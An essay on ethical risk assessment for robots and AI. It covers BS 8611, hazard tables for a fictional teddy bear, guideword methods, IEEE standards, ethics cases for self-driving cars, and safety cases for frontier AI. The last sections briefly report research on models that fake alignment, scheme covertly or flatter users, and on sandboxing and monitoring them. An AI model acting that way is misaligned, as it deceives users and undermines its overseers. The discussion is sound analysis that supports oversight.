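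Much of the remaining advice also comes from machine safety. Designers should first try "inherently ethical design", which avoids the hazard. If that isn't practicable, they add safeguards, and they also provide warnings and manuals. They should reduce ethical risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the same test used for physical risk. They also have to consider harm that people only perceive, because even a harmless robot can frighten them.

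Under BS 8611's rough limit on risk, a robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing. For a robot that reminds people to take medicine, the natural comparison is a home carer. This benchmark is sensible, and it doesn't require that the robot never lie. But somebody would have to find out how often carers nag or mislead the people they look after. A fault in the robot's software would also affect every home that uses it, whereas a carer who nags or misleads affects only a few.

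The 2016 edition of BS 8611 also mentions an optional "ethical verification system", which would monitor the robot's actions independently of the main controller, much as an ethical governor does. A robot could have several of these, such as one for privacy and another for environmental effects, but the designers would then have to decide what happens when they conflict. A team following BS 8611 can therefore build a governor, but it doesn't have to, and nobody will certify the governor if it does.

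### Guidance with no claim of compliance

BSI's foreword describes BS 8611 as guidance and tells readers not to quote it as a specification or code of practice. Nobody, including a robot's manufacturer, may claim to comply with it.

The clause on verification gives some idea why. To check whether a robot is ethical enough for its intended use, a team needs a precise ethical specification, which the drafters accept may be difficult to obtain. The same robot might also produce different results with different users. The clause lists six ways of checking: asking users, consulting experts, verifying the software, running compliance tests, assessing the legal position, and assessing the economic and social effects. Some of these can give a definite answer, as when software verification shows that a robot deletes a recording. But patients asked whether the robot treats them with dignity may well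 disagree.

An incomplete list of hazards also does less damage as guidance than as a specification. In their worked example, Winfield and Winkle found at least five hazards that were missing from the 2016 edition, including weak security and the lack of a data log for investigating accidents. If BS 8611 had been a specification, a manufacturer could have met it in full with a toy that was easy to hack. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) also noted, in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots*, that the guide lists both deception and anthropomorphism as hazards but has a guideline only for deception.

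BSI withdrew the 2016 edition on 27 March 2023 and replaced it with BS 8611:2023. In its proposal for the revision, BSI explained that new types of robot had appeared since 2016, with new ethical hazards. The revision updated the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and verification, and the remaining changes were editorial. BSI also warned in the proposal that the suggested mitigations might not be enough in every scenario.

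BS 8611 is still guidance. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) uses the new edition and describes it as having 20 hazards in four groups, though it takes that description from a 2019 article.

### ISO 13482 and physical harm

The international standard ISO 13482 covers some of the same robots but a different kind of harm. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), the 2014 edition applies to mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them, but not to toys or medical robots. The hazards it covers include battery charging, the robot's movements, wrong decisions by the robot, and people failing to notice the robot. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of what communities want from robots meant to improve wellbeing, found that the standard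 does not appear to cover psychological or emotional safety.

ISO 13482 sets safety requirements, and a manufacturer can have a robot independently tested against them. The standard covers hazards such as the care robot running over its user's foot, provided regulators don't class the robot as a medical device. It doesn't cover the robot falsely telling its user that the tablet is a vitamin if nobody gets hurt. BS 8611 would treat that lie as a hazard, but it gives only advice and has no test for the robot to fail.

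### A risk assessment for a teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle's RoboTed is a fictional teddy bear with a camera in each eye, a chatbot and an internet connection. It recognises its owner, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings and crawls. Parents can also use it as a child minder, watching, listening and speaking through it remotely. Winfield and Winkle looked for hazards in the design and rated the likelihood of each as high, medium or low.

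| Hazard | Level | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trips over the bear | Medium | Make a sound when it crawls |
| The battery overheats | Medium | Use lower-risk rechargeable batteries |
| The child becomes addicted to it | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep now" function |
| The child believes it has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| The child can't tell who is listening | High | Announce child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
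| The parents rely on it to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minder function |
| The child finds it eerie | Low | Use a cartoon voice and try it out with children early |
| Hackers take control | High | Encrypt communications and protect passwords |
| Someone steals personal data | Medium | Delete data at once, in a way auditors can check |
| Nobody can investigate an accident | High | Build in a secure data logger |
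| Materials are unsustainable | Medium | Use sustainable materials and avoid plastics |
| Nobody can repair it | Medium | Use replaceable parts |
| It ends up in landfill | Medium | Design it for recycling |

Some of these are ordinary product safety hazards. A subtler one is that the child can't tell who is listening. She might tell the bear a secret while her parents are listening. She might also tell it something she is too embarrassed to say to them directly, hoping they will hear, when the bear is working by itself.

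The ratings are crude because they measure only likelihood, so a battery that might catch fire and a bear that cannot be recycled are both rated medium. Winfield and Winkle argue in the text that "the risk and its consequences" of the child-minder function are too great. The most important decision therefore depended on a judgement of severity, which the table has no column for.

That decision was also the strongest mitigation in the exercise, and it added nothing to the bear. An engineer could instead have kept the child-minding function and added a monitor, perhaps an alarm that sounds when no adult has been in the room for ten minutes. The monitor would then have needed a sensor, a target reliability and some way to tell adults from children. Winfield and Winkle removed the function so that it could not fail, just as a process engineer designs a hazard out of a plant before adding a safety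 trip.

Removing the child minder also deals with the child's confusion about who is listening, since the parents can no longer listen in. This one change therefore removes two of the four hazards rated high. It wouldn't keep out hackers, because the bear still sends speech to the cloud. It might also remove the reason many parents would buy the bear, which would be harder to accept for a real product than for this fictional one.

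The closest thing to a safety function in the table is "needs to sleep now", which would limit how long the child plays. An engineer could make such a timer extremely reliable. But nobody knows how many minutes of play lead to addiction, so parents could learn very little about their child's risk from the timer's reliability figure.

The method has also been tried on a commercial toy. In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues assessed Purrble, a small plush animal that helps children manage their emotions. It vibrates like a racing heart and calms down when the child strokes it. Purrble has no camera, microphone or network connection, so the team found no privacy or security risks. But they found that it might cause anxiety, for instance if a child came to depend on it and the batteries ran out. They could not settle on one rating for the hazard that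 Purrble might disturb relationships at home, and entered it as "L/M/H" because so much depended on the family.

Purrble's manufacturer told the team that it had certificates confirming that the toy met international safety standards. For the ethical hazards, the team could offer only a table of suggestions, such as a battery indicator and limits on use. The paper doesn't report whether the company adopted any of them.

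### Guidewords for ethical hazards

*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts HAZOP, the guideword method from process plants, to make the search for hazards more systematic. EHAZOP's seven guidewords are "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never".

When guidewords are applied to a tank, "more pressure" means more than the designers intended. EHAZOP makes an important change by defining "more" as more than the user expects. A robot can therefore do exactly what its makers intended and still be hazardous, for example because the user never realised that it was watching their face. This seems right for ethics, because whether someone is deceived or secretly monitored depends largely on what they believe is going on.

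Menon and colleagues tried the method on ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, and gave it three functions:

- At a set time, it goes to the user and reminds them to take their medicine.
- If the user seems lonely, it offers to set up a video call with a relative.
- If the user hasn't moved for a while, it suggests stretching exercises and gives feedback.

They ran out of time and discussed only the video calls, the exercises and ARI's physical design, unfortunately leaving out the medicine reminder.

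Even so, they recorded 21 entries covering about a dozen hazards, since several came up more than once. Most participants thought they might have found the simpler hazards, such as the loss of privacy from constant monitoring, without guidewords. Other hazards emerged only after longer discussion. If ARI keeps treating the user's expressions as signs of loneliness, the user may begin to see them as a problem. The user may also come to prefer ARI's apparent concern to the company of other people.

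Two of the hazards weren't in BS 8611. Menon and colleagues called the first "erosion of confidence". ARI might wrongly conclude that someone is lonely, and the person might trust the robot enough to doubt their own feelings. The second was "lack of associative control". Because ARI offers company only as a cure for feeling bad, the user may gradually associate seeing people with being unhappy. Both hazards are plausible, and neither would be easy to spot by reading through a list of standard hazards.

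The five participants in the workshop were the paper's five authors, who had backgrounds in architecture, narrative analysis, ethics and assistive robotics. They agreed afterwards that the method was useful. A trial like this can show that the guidewords help people identify hazards, including new ones, but without a comparison group it can't show that five people would find fewer in the same time without them. It also can't show that older users or their families could use the method, although involving such people was a large part of its purpose. Menon and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and propose a larger study with a more varied group.

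A useful next test would be to give the same robot to several teams, some with the guidewords and some with only the BS 8611 list, and compare the hazards they find. This would also show how consistently people name hazards. In the ARI workshop, participants disagreed about whether a user who credits the robot with medical authority is a case of "inappropriate trust" or "deception". They also recorded "deception" for a user who doesn't take ARI seriously because it is small, which is a very loose use of the word.

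The method is still changing. The project's website, Stories and Computing, lists ten guidewords instead of seven. It recommends EHAZOP only for robots that deal with the public, but says teams can also apply it to AI without a body, such as a chatbot. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 did not cover such systems, as its drafters acknowledged.

### Values, transparency and failing safely

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, began its own work on the ethics of autonomous systems in April 2016. By 2020 it had set up 13 working groups to draft standards. Three of the resulting standards, IEEE 7000, 7001 and 7009, come closer than BS 8611 to something an outsider could check.

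IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for finding out what people value and building it into a system. The team describes the system and where it will operate, and identifies the people it will affect. With those people, the team works out which values are at stake, considering the system's consequences, its effects on people's character, and the duties it might breach. The team then ranks the values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. An older person might say they want the robot to treat them as an adult. The team could record this as the value of autonomy and derive a requirement that the robot drop a subject after one clear refusal.

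An organisation can claim to have followed IEEE 7000, unlike BS 8611, but the claim is only about its process. Two companies could carry out every step properly and still build robots that respond differently to a refusal, because they consulted different people or ranked the values differently. Ladkin's objection to software SILs therefore applies here too, since following a careful process doesn't establish how well the product behaves.

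Hazard analysis also doesn't solve the practical problem of finding out what a robot did. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues call ethical risk assessment the cornerstone of ethical governance but consider it insufficient on its own. Designers must also build in transparency, so that people can find out how and why a system made a decision.

IEEE 7001, also from 2021, defines testable levels of transparency. It has a separate scale for each group with different information needs, including users, the general public, certifiers and accident investigators. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At level 1, users get documentation that explains how the system behaves. At level 3, they can ask the robot why it just did something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in another situation.

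Level 4 would be worth having for the care robot. A user could ask, "What will you do if I say no?" If the robot answered, "I will tell your daughter", the user would at least know about the monitoring.

Transparency levels are the nearest thing in these standards to a graded ethical requirement. One person can choose a level for a product, and another can check whether the product reaches it. But a SIL limits how often a function may fail, whereas a transparency level describes how much the system can explain and sets no failure rate. Transparency is also unusually easy to grade, because much of it consists of features that engineers can build and inspectors can look for. It is harder to imagine similar levels for a requirement such as not coercing someone.

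For accident investigators, transparency mostly means records. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes a fictional case in which an older woman called Rose falls at home and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The witnesses barely remember the robot, but its log shows that it had been losing contact with the smart home's hub over the previous 24 hours. Rose's alarm bracelet, which she had forgotten to wear, depended on the same hub as the robot's emergency call, so a single fault could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The log didn't help Rose at the time, but the investigators used it to recommend a backup connection.

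IEEE 7009 concerns fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The project's original scope included ways to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. This is close to ordinary functional safety, which may be why the scope included certification. The standard would help the care robot's designers once they knew what a safe state was, but they would still have to decide whether a robot that has stopped talking and left a heart patient's tablet on the table has failed safely.

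### Who has used the standards

At least six published studies have applied BS 8611 or built on it. Besides RoboTed, Purrble and ARI, they concern a nursing robot, a hospital disinfection robot and several fictional robot swarms.

The best evidence that BS 8611 can influence a real design comes from PfleKoRo, a German project developing a robot arm to help nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, used BS 8611 to organise the ethical side of the work. They collected risks from the literature, from 16 nurses in three focus groups, and from interviews with four patients and four relatives. A health researcher and an engineer then entered the ethical risks in the project's main risk analysis, which followed ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

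Because the ethical risks were in the main analysis, the engineers had to deal with them in the same way as a broken bone or an electrical fault. For example, the literature suggested that a robot might work less well for some groups of people, and the team realised that this one might misjudge the position of a patient's leg if the patient had dark skin. No nurse, patient or relative had raised this problem. The team added a requirement that the robot handle different skin colours, voices and accents equally well.

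Nielsen and colleagues found BS 8611 helpful because it took them beyond listing risks to addressing them. They also found that it gave little guidance on method. It recommends involving the people affected but doesn't describe how, and they thought people without an engineering background might find it unfamiliar. The robot was still at an early stage, and they planned to evaluate a prototype later, so the study shows an effect on the requirements but not yet on patients.

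In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined BS 8611 with an "ethics canvas", a worksheet for discussing a project's ethical effects. In the swarm study, Winfield and colleagues assessed four imaginary systems, including delivery robots and firefighting drones. The drones might put out fires people had lit on purpose, such as barbecues or controlled burns. The team rated this risk as high, and a human would have to approve each intervention to guard against it. No commercial swarm was in use at the time, so the exercise could influence designs early, but nobody could check the ratings against experience.

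This is a modest record for a ten-year-old standard. Winfield co-wrote four of the six studies, so much of the published experience comes from one researcher's circle. The nursing, toy and swarm studies all end with recommendations or requirements. None of them measures harm to users or compares robots designed with BS 8611 to robots designed without it. Companies may use the guide without publishing anything, but outsiders can't learn from unpublished use whether it works.

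BS 8611 is also awkward to use in law. In the swarm study, Winfield and colleagues explain that regulation needs a law, a regulator and standards the regulator can enforce. BS 8611 can't serve as one of those standards because it is a guide with which nobody can claim to comply. A hospital could still use it in a contract by requiring the supplier to do an ethical risk assessment and hand over the results. In the nursing and toy studies, however, researchers chose to do the assessment themselves, and the papers mention no buyer or regulator who required it.

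If an assessment is voluntary, a company can ignore the problem that would cost the most to fix. Winfield and colleagues admit in the toy study that they don't know whether companies could make an adequate return if they adopted all the suggested mitigations. They see considerable value in a quality mark for responsibly designed toys, which would give careful manufacturers something to show customers. Such a mark would reintroduce a kind of certification, which IEEE already offers for AI systems under its CertifAIEd programme. *Who Owns The Robot?* notes that commercial auditing services exist for AI without a body but are still limited for robots. It also cites Winfield and his colleague Matthew Studley on a gap in the regulation of robots in private homes, where the care robot would work.

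### Is the assessment too subjective?

Critics can object that ethical risk assessment depends too much on who carries it out, and its supporters largely accept the facts behind this objection. Winfield and Winkle call it "a subjective process" that succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. They add that hazards such as over-trust have no agreed measures, and that the risk of psychological harm may vary between cultures.

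The nursing study shows how much the answers can depend on whom the team asks. When the nurses chose the most important issues, they mentioned safety ten times, the effort of using the robot eight times and staffing once. But six of the eight patients and relatives worried that the hospital might count the robot as a member of staff. The nurses also disagreed among themselves about the robot's camera, which some found intrusive and others saw no problem with.

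Winfield and Winkle respond that designers should consult users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with help from psychologists or social scientists, rather than rely on their own judgement. They also say designers should repeat the assessment as the product develops. In the swarm study, Winfield and colleagues want a mixed team of designers and outsiders, because in their experience people without a technical background help the group to think differently.

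Supporters can point out that conventional risk assessment relies on judgement too. A HAZOP team has to imagine how a valve might close, and it can miss things. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined three assessments of factory robots and found that all three considered only some of the physical and ergonomic hazards. They left out psychological stress and the way the work was organised, which a thorough assessment should have included.

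This reply works well for finding hazards. If one team misses a hazard, another may catch it, and discussing an extra one takes little more than an hour. The reply works less well for rating hazards. When the tank's engineers estimate that a valve will close wrongly once a year, they can eventually correct the estimate from the plant's records. Nobody has comparable records for a child's addiction to a teddy bear, so a rating of "medium" could stay wrong for as long as the toy is on sale. Asking more people would make the rating fairer and perhaps more sensible, but it would still be an opinion about what is likely to happen. Such an opinion is enough for deciding which hazard to work on first, and in RoboTed's case it was enough for removing the child minder.

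## The case for arguing ethics in a structured written case

A team that follows BS 8611 can rate an ethical hazard "medium" without explaining why. If the team had to write down its reasons and evidence, an outsider could look for weak points and challenge them. Safety engineers already write such a document, called a safety case. A group of researchers, mostly connected with the University of York, think people should do the same for ethics.

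A safety case argues for a main claim, for instance that a tank will overpressurise no more than once in 1,000 years. Engineers usually support the claim by splitting it into smaller ones, until each rests on evidence such as test records. Many draw the argument as a tree, in a notation that the University of York developed in the 1990s. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, as Porter, Habli and colleagues recount in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022).

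The care robot's makers might claim that it never coerces a user who refuses a tablet. They could argue that it gives at most two reminders and then stops, and cite logs from a trial in people's homes as evidence. A nurse who read the case might object that nobody in the trial had dementia. The makers would then have to run another trial, change the robot, or narrow the claim to users without dementia. This process doesn't require a failure probability or a separate governor, although proofs about a governor could serve as evidence.

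### An ethics case beside the safety case

Menon and Alexander (2017), in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose an "ethics case" to accompany the safety case of a self-driving car. They distinguish engineering ethics from implemented ethics, which people often confuse. Engineering ethics are the principles that engineers follow at work, such as honesty, rigour and respect for the law. Implemented ethics govern how the car behaves on the road, including how far it puts its passengers' safety ahead of other people's, what data it shares and how courteously it drives.

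Scrupulous engineers can build a car whose behaviour many people find wrong. Dishonest engineers cause a different problem, because nobody can rely on their test records. The ethics case therefore has to deal with both. Its overall claim is that the car's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its proposed context of use, and three claims support it:

- The developers defined adequate engineering ethics and kept to them. Audit and training records could serve as evidence.
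- They specified the implemented ethics adequately, in line with the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where the car will drive. Here they could cite laws, standards and public consultations.
- Their design and risk decisions make the car behave closely enough to those implemented ethics.

The words "closely enough" are there because Menon and Alexander think no system can be absolutely ethical, just as none can be absolutely safe. They say developers should list the gaps between the specified ethics and the car's behaviour, and apply the ALARP test to them. This seems reasonable for courteous driving but harder to accept for deception, since a company would have to argue that some lies cost too much to prevent.

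The claim about local norms may be the hardest to support. Menon and Alexander accept that people may not agree on which ethics to implement, and that acceptable behaviour varies between countries and uses. A car can comply with a community's norms only where the community has settled them, and even then the norm it follows might treat some members badly.

In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) extended the scheme to autonomous systems in general and expanded the three claims to five. Developers must also show that the ethical requirements keep their meaning when engineers break them down into design details, and that the finished system meets them. Much of this comes from a British defence standard for programmable electronics. The standard also has a principle about how confident developers should be that they have met the others. Menon and Alexander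 left its ethical counterpart to later work, so their scheme gives the ethics case a structure but doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be. An integrity level would serve a similar purpose to the missing principle.

### When total risk falls but cyclists' risk rises

A self-driving car might keep closer to a small car than to a lorry in the next lane. That protects its own passengers but moves some of the risk to the people in the small car. Menon and Alexander found that many safety guides give little help with such choices and ask only that the system's overall risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

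An example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose a city replaces all its human-driven cars with self-driving ones and can choose between two designs. One stays well away from oncoming traffic and so passes close to cyclists. The other gives cyclists more room but drives closer to the oncoming lane. The table gives invented numbers of serious injuries per year.

| Group | People | Human drivers | Close-passing design | Wide-passing design |
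|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 200,000 | 300 | 150 | 195 |
| Pedestrians | 200,000 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Cyclists | 20,000 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | | 500 | 350 | 355 |

The close-passing design cuts total injuries by 30 per cent. But a cyclist's yearly risk of injury rises from 4 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, and cyclists' share of injuries rises from 16 to about 29 per cent.

The manufacturer can still argue that the total risk is ALARP. Suppose every other improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. The only change left is the wide-passing design, which would add five injuries a year, so a test of total risk gives no reason to adopt it. The manufacturer can therefore make the ALARP claim, although cyclists are being hurt, without having been asked, for a safety gain that goes mostly to people in cars. With the wide-passing design, all three groups would be safer than they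 were with human drivers. Someone could reasonably say that this isn't worth five more injuries a year, but the manufacturer could complete the ALARP argument without considering whether it is.

Menon and Alexander hold that developers must explicitly justify moving risk from some people to others, even when the total risk falls. They compare an imagined vehicle that has fewer collisions, but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone, with compulsory vaccination, which lowers deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people. Many people accept vaccination but few would accept the vehicle, so the justification matters.

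To help developers state a policy for balancing risks against each other, Menon and Alexander describe four, which they call "risk profiles". Under one of these, fairness in improvement, developers try to reduce every risk by a similar amount. Menon and Alexander link this profile to imitating a human driver, since the risks then keep roughly their old relation to each other. In the invented city, it favours the wide-passing design, because the close-passing one doesn't reduce the risk to cyclists.

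Under fairness in outcome, developers try to bring all the risks to a similar level, so they reduce the greatest first. This policy also favours the wide-passing design, but the two policies then lead to different decisions. A cyclist would still face a risk of 3 in 1,000, against about 1 in 1,000 for a car occupant, so a team seeking fair outcomes would keep working to reduce the risk to cyclists. A team seeking fair improvement would turn to pedestrians, whose individual risk had fallen least.

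The other two profiles allow some risks to rise. In the long-term risk benefit profile, developers accept more risk now to reduce it later. The manufacturer might release the close-passing car at once and promise better software for cyclists in three years. Menon and Alexander would allow this only as an adjustment to another profile, because the developer may be unable to show that the short-term risk is ALARP. The cyclists injured in the meantime may also not be the ones who benefit.

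With external risk transfer, developers accept more risk in one part of a system to lower the risk across the whole. For example, a car that brakes early at a junction might be hit from behind more often but make the junction safer for everyone else. Menon and Alexander add that ALARP doesn't allow developers to give up safety for a different kind of benefit, such as better computer security.

A manufacturer that has to name its profile in an ethics case gives a cyclists' group something specific to dispute, even though the profile doesn't establish which distribution of risk is right.

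### A decision nobody could reasonably reject

Porter and colleagues wrote a general template for ethics cases. Its top claim is that using a particular system for a stated purpose in a stated setting is ethically acceptable. They call a use acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it", an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection counts only if it would be reasonable coming from someone who accepts that other people have interests too.

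Four principles from medical ethics support the claim. The system should benefit the people it affects (beneficence), cause them no unjustified harm (non-maleficence), and respect their capacity to live by their own reasons (autonomy). It should also distribute benefits, risks and limits on autonomy fairly (justice). A fifth principle, transparency, helps people check the other four.

A team using the template first lists the affected groups. It then fills in separate tables for the benefits to each group, the risks that remain after safety work, and the limits on each group's autonomy. The team must estimate how likely each benefit or risk is and how much it matters to the group it affects.

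The autonomy part is the closest to the ethical constraints under debate. The team has to show that the system doesn't unduly nudge or coerce people, doesn't deceive or misinform them, and takes into account the features of a situation that they would want it to. A woman riding alone in a robo-taxi at night, for instance, might not want it to pick up a drunken stag party. People should also be able to give informed consent or opt out, and to stop the machine or get out of its way. Secret monitoring would fail the consent requirement, and the harms also include loss of privacy.

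No one can ask every pedestrian in a city for consent, and Porter and colleagues suggest that trustworthy regulators could give it on people's behalf. That may be a sensible way to run a city, but it's closer to official permission than to consent. In the care robot's case, it would be a poor substitute for asking the user, which the maker can do.

The team then uses the three tables to argue that the distribution is fair. It must first get rid of certain combinations:

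- a group that bears risk and gets no benefit
- a group that bears risk for very little benefit and gets no compensation
- a group that bears risk and also has its autonomy unduly constrained

If the team can't remove them by changing the system or its surroundings, or by compensating people, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

The close-passing car appears to fail at once, because cyclists bear more risk and get nothing in return. Its manufacturer might reply that cyclists benefit from cleaner air, or sometimes ride in cars themselves. Almost any group gets some benefit from almost any system, so the ban on pure risk-bearing is easy to satisfy. The compensation rule is harder to evade, although people would still have to agree on what counts as very little benefit. Even so, the template requires the manufacturer to consider the cyclists specifically,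 which the ALARP claim for the whole system did not.

Next, the team checks that the system won't entrench existing inequalities, for example by giving most passengers a more convenient service that disabled people can't use. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the remaining issues. They move back and forth between their judgements about the case, general ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. This method, called reflective equilibrium, is best known from the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to be present so that the richest and most powerful don't dominate the discussion.

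Their worked case is a robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The affected groups are the passengers, other people in the area, the workers who build and run the service, the manufacturer, the operator and the council. Porter and colleagues imagine that these groups might agree to the service on conditions like these:

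- The council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed level.
- Planners alter the streets to protect vulnerable passengers and pedestrians.
- Someone consults residents again, to make sure the taxis aren't unduly changing their daily habits.
- The developer and operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
- Human taxi drivers get compensation, such as retraining or other work.

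These conditions are concrete, and a hazard analysis of the vehicle alone would probably have produced few of them. But no taxi drivers or residents took part, so the case can't show that real groups would reach agreement. Even if they did, their agreement wouldn't prove that nobody else could reasonably object.

Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy. They are also unsure whom the case should include. A robo-taxi affects the people who mine its raw materials, the people who label images to train it, and perhaps future generations. Including them all could make the case unmanageable, but leaving them out could hide some of the worst harms.

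### A city chooses its fleet

Environmental damage is another harm to weigh. *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) uses the same template to compare plans for an imaginary city that wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with driverless electric vehicles. Fleet A has 500 light vehicles, half with two seats and half with four. Fleet B has 250 light vehicles and 25 buses. Fleet C has 175 shuttles that carry up to eight people each.

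They rated the effects on each group from "−−" (much worse than now) to "++" (much better). These are some of the results:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety ranking | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Carbon dioxide per day | 11,250 kg | 21,750 kg | 11,500 kg |
| Transport for lone travellers | ++ | + | no change |
| Transport for families with young children | − | − | + |
| Transport for people with mobility needs | −− | −− | no change |
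| Jobs for bus drivers | −− | − | −− |
| Lone travellers' control over their journeys | ++ | + | − |

Government limits may rule out some options before anyone compares them. The city carries 250,000 passenger-kilometres a day, so Fleet B emits 87 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre. A limit of 50 grams would exclude it, but a limit of 100 grams would not. McDermid and colleagues think governments should set such limits, managers should choose the design, and engineers should mainly supply the information.

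Fleet C does best on most measures, but bus drivers lose their jobs and a lone traveller may have to share a small vehicle with strangers late at night. McDermid and colleagues suggest retraining the drivers and adding some light vehicles for people who want to travel alone. In their figures, the light vehicles score lower than the shuttles on all four crash-safety ratings, so a passenger who travels alone to avoid strangers would accept a greater crash risk. They don't discuss this trade-off, and the team would have to fill in the tables again for the revised fleet.

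No formula turns the plus and minus signs into a decision, and the ratings are McDermid and colleagues' own value judgements. They would leave the trade-offs to reflective equilibrium, but their example does not show a group of people doing it. They also think it is too much to expect a technically trained engineer to take responsibility for all these concerns or have the competence to handle them. They suggest training a small number of senior engineers in ethics or environmental science as a second speciality.

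### Safety cases for the most capable AI

The leading AI companies have also taken up safety cases, though mainly for catastrophic risks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published sample arguments.

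In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

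In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections at each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. When staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After public release, it guards against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI could cite the results of these measures as evidence in a safety case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, have begun to assess its models and safeguards from within the company.

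Feakins and colleagues support the use of safety cases for AI but think most of the work so far misunderstands their purpose. Typically, developers finish a model, test it for dangerous abilities, and then argue that it is safe to release. Aviation engineers rely on careful decisions throughout an engine's design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want a case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the model. OpenAI's later guidelines partly do this by starting in training.

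They also found gaps in the reasoning. One published example cites evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. A model might fail every hacking test it was given and still be dangerous, perhaps because the tests were too narrow. The case should include an argument for why the results support such a broad claim.

Scope is a larger problem for ethical constraints. One influential proposal defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could do many smaller harms, for example by flattering users in ways that reinforce their biases or harm them psychologically. A model that told small lies to a million people might never appear in a safety case that uses this definition of catastrophe. When safety cases discuss deception, they usually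 treat it as a possible route to catastrophe, whereas an ethics case would also count the wrong done to the person deceived.

Feakins and colleagues' own example keeps the narrower scope, with the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards they consider are a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and a model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. For each, they sketch arguments about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

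A structured case can also make someone accountable for the risk that remains. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. In a safety case, the person responsible for the risk would have to accept what remains or fund more work to reduce it. An ethics case could require whoever is responsible for a care robot's lies to make the same choice.

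### Persuasive but unsound cases

The main objection to a written case is that it can persuade people without being sound. The developer writes the case and chooses the evidence, and it usually wants to release the system. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company has already decided to do. In 2008, the safety engineer Timothy Kelly complained of "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that nobody uses once they are written. More recently, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's judgement, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

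Feakins and colleagues largely accept this as a criticism of badly made cases. They reply that developers build a good case over years of risk management, collecting evidence as they go rather than just before release. This should make last-minute rationalisation harder, but a company would still have the same motive and could choose its evidence selectively throughout those years.

A written structure makes bad reasoning easier to find. Feakins and colleagues could spot the gap in the cyberattack argument because its designers had laid it out step by step. In a long prose report, the same gap might have gone unnoticed. But these critics also read the case closely and had no stake in it. A company that showed its case only to friendly readers would gain much less.

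One proposal for AI would have reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues oppose this. They report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that the two would work badly together. The idea seems especially worth trying in ethics, because the people a system affects, such as cyclists or patients, may understand what is wrong with it better than its makers do.

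The objection is more serious for ethics than for safety because, as with the ratings for the teddy bear, experience may never expose a mistake. An example is a false claim that a robo-taxi doesn't "unduly" influence residents. Porter and colleagues would have developers monitor benefits and harms for as long as the system is in use, and record uncertainty openly in the tables. Monitoring works for air quality, but nobody yet knows how to monitor undue influence.

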